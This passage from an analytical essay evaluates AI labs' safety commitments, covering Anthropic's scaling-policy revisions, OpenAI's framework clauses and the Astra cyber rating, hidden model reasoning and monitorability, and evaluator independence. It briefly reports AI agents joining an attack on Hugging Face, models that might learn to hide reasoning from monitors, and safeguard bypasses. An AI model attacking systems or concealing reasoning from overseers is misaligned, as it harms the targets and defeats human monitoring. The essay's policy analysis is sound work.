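| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Describing what a model can do helps to sell it, so companies would probably have done that without any commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds.) The low scores are surprising, because a lab has a strong commercial reason to stop anyone from stealing its model. But Wang and colleagues could count only what companies disclosed, and a careful company may not want to describe its security measures. The scores are therefore weak evidence that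 the weights were badly protected.

The highest average score, 92 per cent for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, is inflated because companies that made no models for generating them got full marks. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The Forum has published guidance on keeping commitments like these, which may have helped. But its members are also among the biggest developers, while some of the other signatories hardly develop models at all, so the comparison has the same self-selection problem that made Responsible Care hard to judge.

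Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies signed, or for any company that hadn't signed, so we can't tell from their results whether the commitments changed anything. Some commitments, such as the promise to advance AI safety research, were so vague that almost any lab could meet them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

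### Who published a safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check because it required a public document by a set date.

Anthropic had already published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. So many publications just before the deadline are decent evidence that the promise led some companies to at least write a document.

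*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted a framework by March 2026. If that count is complete, at least four of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul still had none.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's safety framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people understood this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

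The policy did lead to some real work. In May 2025, Anthropic activated protections called ASL-3, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it developed better classifiers to meet this standard and that the cost to the company was reasonable. This is the company's own account, but it is specific and plausible.

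Anthropic also loosened the policy several times. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, it decided that the security standard needn't stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is fair, but a lab acting strategically would also relax a standard just as it came into force.

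The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and separated the safeguards it would adopt whatever its competitors did from stronger ones it recommended for the whole industry.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for models that could automate AI research. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, central records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review.

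Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if one lab paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also found that tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Finally, it considered some of the strongest safeguards impossible for one company to achieve, citing a report by RAND, a research institute, that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

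Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because an admission could have forced a pause. They also point out that the promise always had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

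*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the change as abandoning many previous commitments. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was binding. But they came to see the new policy more favourably, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and thought it better for the company to admit that it might not. They still worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

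Anthropic kept its promise while doing so took little sacrifice, then dropped the commitment to pause before it had to act on it. A careless lab would almost certainly have done the same, but so might a careful lab that expected a lone pause to let a worse lab take the lead. Suppose 90 per cent of careless labs and 60 per cent of careful ones would have dropped the commitment. Someone who had thought Anthropic 50 per cent likely to be careful should then lower that to 40 per cent. The decision did more damage to trust in the promise itself, since few people will now expect a voluntary policy to make any lab pause on its own.

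### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now says it will delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the model's risks are contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither situation is likely to arise often, because the leading labs are usually only months apart and know little about one another's security. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

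Another, more useful new promise is that Anthropic will make a serious effort to match any significantly better safeguard a competitor adopts, if it can do so at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model for this. If other labs made the same promise, good safeguards would spread faster and give the lab that invented them less of a lasting advantage.

Provos sees a commercial strategy in the new policy. He argues that Anthropic can keep building more powerful models while asking the government to require rivals to build the kind of safety apparatus it already has. Williams and Freund made almost the opposite complaint in March. They wrote that if the problem is that acting alone puts any lab at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. The policy change alone isn't enough to establish Anthropic's motive, because a sincere lab and a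 strategic one could both drop the promise and ask for binding rules.

### Clauses about what rivals do

OpenAI had added a similar condition almost a year earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

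Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework includes a looser condition, under which the company's adoption of the protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

The argument for such clauses is that a strict safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose one lab's model blocks 95 per cent of requests for help with an attack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50 per cent. A determined attacker will use the rival's model, so the first lab loses customers to false alarms and prevents few attacks.

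However, OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and the least careful lab could end up setting the standard for everyone. If the first lab goes from blocking 95 per cent of attackers' requests to blocking 60 per cent, it is still more protective than its rival. But if the rival later fixes its model or a court takes it offline, attackers can still use the first lab's weakened model. OpenAI doesn't promise to restore the old safeguards in that case. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, and that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who responded.

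A promise with one of these clauses is easier to make, because it no longer binds the lab when a less careful rival moves first. A careless lab could therefore make it too, so the promise is weaker evidence that a lab is careful. But a lab is more likely to keep a promise that never requires it to fall behind.

In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It says it will handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

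The laws that now require safety frameworks may not make these voluntary policies more binding. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to comply with the law, and OpenAI's applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework. A developer that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy probably faces no fine.

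### The delay to OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI's framework slowed its development of a model called Astra. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that OpenAI was pausing some work and slowing Astra's development.

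OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly, with stronger protections against harmful hacking (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

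Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI hasn't said when it would otherwise have released the model, so outsiders can't calculate the delay or its cost in sales. If the release had been due in September anyway, the framework may have required little from OpenAI beyond staff time.

The episode still counts in OpenAI's favour. Labs have a reason to deny that a model has crossed an expensive threshold, and OpenAI admitted it within a day of concluding that its model had. But the admission also advertised the model's capabilities, and it came a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when hiding the result would have been especially risky. A careless lab might have done the same. A delay of several months while a rival took OpenAI's customers would have been much stronger evidence.

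OpenAI's rating of Astra seems to have been right. On 1 December 2026, three months after the release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Astra had broken into the Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model extra access at the start. The Institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating.

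### Why OpenAI hid its model's reasoning

When OpenAI released its model o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the long chain of reasoning the model wrote before answering. OpenAI said this safety decision was partly commercial. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user.

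OpenAI had a safety argument for hiding the model's reasoning from customers. If it trained the model to keep its reasoning polite and acceptable, the model might learn to leave out exactly what a monitor needs to see. So the company wanted to leave the reasoning alone, but it didn't want to show customers text that it hadn't trained to be acceptable. The commercial argument is that a competitor could use the full reasoning to train its own model.

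Hiding the reasoning made o1 less useful to some customers. Developers paid for the hidden text as part of the model's output but couldn't read it to find out why an answer was wrong. Some developers complained that this was a step backwards for transparency. Outside researchers also lost a way to study how the model worked.

The competitive benefit seems to have been short-lived. In January 2025, four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable reasoning ability that showed its reasoning in full. OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries soon afterwards.

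The safety reason has held up better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) devotes nearly 30 pages to how well people can monitor the model, including a test by the UK AI Security Institute. If monitoring had been only an excuse, OpenAI would have had little reason to do so much work on it two years later. But monitoring requires only that OpenAI can read the reasoning. OpenAI could also have let trusted outside researchers read the reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, which would still have protected the company from competitors.

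### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of selling it to everyone. According to Provos, the company said the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws, including some that had gone undetected despite decades of scrutiny. The restriction was meant to give defenders time to fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

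The restriction cost Anthropic sales, but probably only for about two months, because the company released Fable 5 to the public in June. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much money it gave up. If it was short of computing power, it may have lost very little, since it couldn't have served many more customers.

Anthropic gained a lot of publicity and an argument for stricter rules on releasing models by restricting access to Mythos Preview. The restriction also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos Preview's answers. A commercially minded lab could therefore have made the same choice. However, Anthropic opened access to the next generation once it had classifiers to block misuse, which fits the explanation that it restricted access for safety.

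Provos thinks Anthropic exaggerated how special the model was. Amazon researchers later found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and export controls briefly forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic then pointed out that less capable models could reproduce the researchers' findings. Provos accuses the company of calling the same ability alarming when that supported its policy argument and ordinary when it didn't.

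This criticism is only partly fair. The Amazon findings mostly concerned minor, known flaws, whereas Anthropic's claims in April concerned unknown ones, so both could be true. Provos's experiments support the criticism better. Using his own software, he got an open-weight model to build a complete attack that broke out of QEMU, a program for running one computer system inside another. But Provos is a security expert, and a model that needs less expert help could still be more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute also found Mythos Preview unusual at the time because no earlier model had beaten its small test network.

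The head start may not have helped defenders much. Provos cites a report in which the telecoms company Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack. The median time to fix one was 43 days. Two months is therefore enough for many organisations that act promptly, but most flaws would remain open somewhere. A fair assessment of the release would need to compare how many serious flaws the selected organisations fixed in those months with how many they would have fixed without it, but nobody has published that comparison.

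### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Outside evaluators could settle some of these disputes, but only if they are free to publish what they find. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest when researchers changed who selected them, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their measurements. Evaluators of AI models have solved the problem of payment better than those of selection and repeat measurement.

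| Evaluator | Who pays | Who controls selection and access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | The lab decides whether to give access before release |
| METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Mainly donors | The lab decides whether to give access |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Not specified in its policy | Anthropic selects them, with its trustees' approval |
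| Gujarat's auditors after the reform | A central fund | Random assignment; the plant couldn't refuse |

METR has said that it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. It still depends on their goodwill, because a lab that dislikes a report could refuse it access next time. This doesn't seem to have stopped METR from publishing unfavourable findings. In August 2026 it reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

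Anthropic has set fairly strict rules for organisations that review its risk reports. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI labs for revenue. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and publish their comments, including any criticism of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic may withhold only confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the choice of reviewer.

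The bigger weakness is that the policy rarely requires a review. It requires one only if Anthropic judges that a model can automate AI research to a very high degree and that the published report leaves out important information. The trustees can also ask for a review.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for when a model counts as automating research. If AI progress would have slowed by half without AI's help, and that help brought it back to its old speed, Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed unless the model could also replace its entire research staff. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture a dramatic acceleration. That is a reasonable definition but a poor trigger for outside review, because a model doing half the work of AI research seems well worth checking. Anthropic says it is running trial reviews before they are required.

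Unannounced checks like those in Gujarat are the hardest part to copy for AI, because an evaluator usually needs the lab to set up access. The lab therefore knows when the test will happen and which version of the model the evaluator will see. In the United States, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed by the end of 2024 to let a government institute test their models directly.

### Ratings and actual incidents

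The best-known rating of the labs is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades each company on areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance, using published evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+. The Institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which may make its graders harsh, but that wouldn't explain why some labs score higher than others.

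Like Wang and colleagues' scores, these grades depend heavily on what labs disclose. A lab with excellent but secret security could get a lower grade than a lab with mediocre security and a good report about it. The grades also can't include unpublished safety research, or accidents that a lab has noticed but not reported.

No published study appears to have linked a lab's safety commitments to fewer incidents. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence on whether voluntary or compulsory rules work better for AI. OpenAI had the highest score in their study, but its agents broke into Hugging Face 19 months after the period they examined. This shows that a high score guarantees little, but one accident doesn't show that the commitments were useless, especially since none of the 30 questions covered how well a company contains its AI agents during tests.

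A better study is possible with the labs' own records. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, which it says it built because of its policy, covered chemical and biological weapons but left many other kinds of misuse to ordinary safeguards. Researchers could compare how often people got around the safeguards on covered and uncovered topics, before and after May 2025. If successful attempts became less common only on the covered topics, the classifiers probably worked. The comparison would need records of failed and successful attempts from before the classifiers existed, which only Anthropic could supply.
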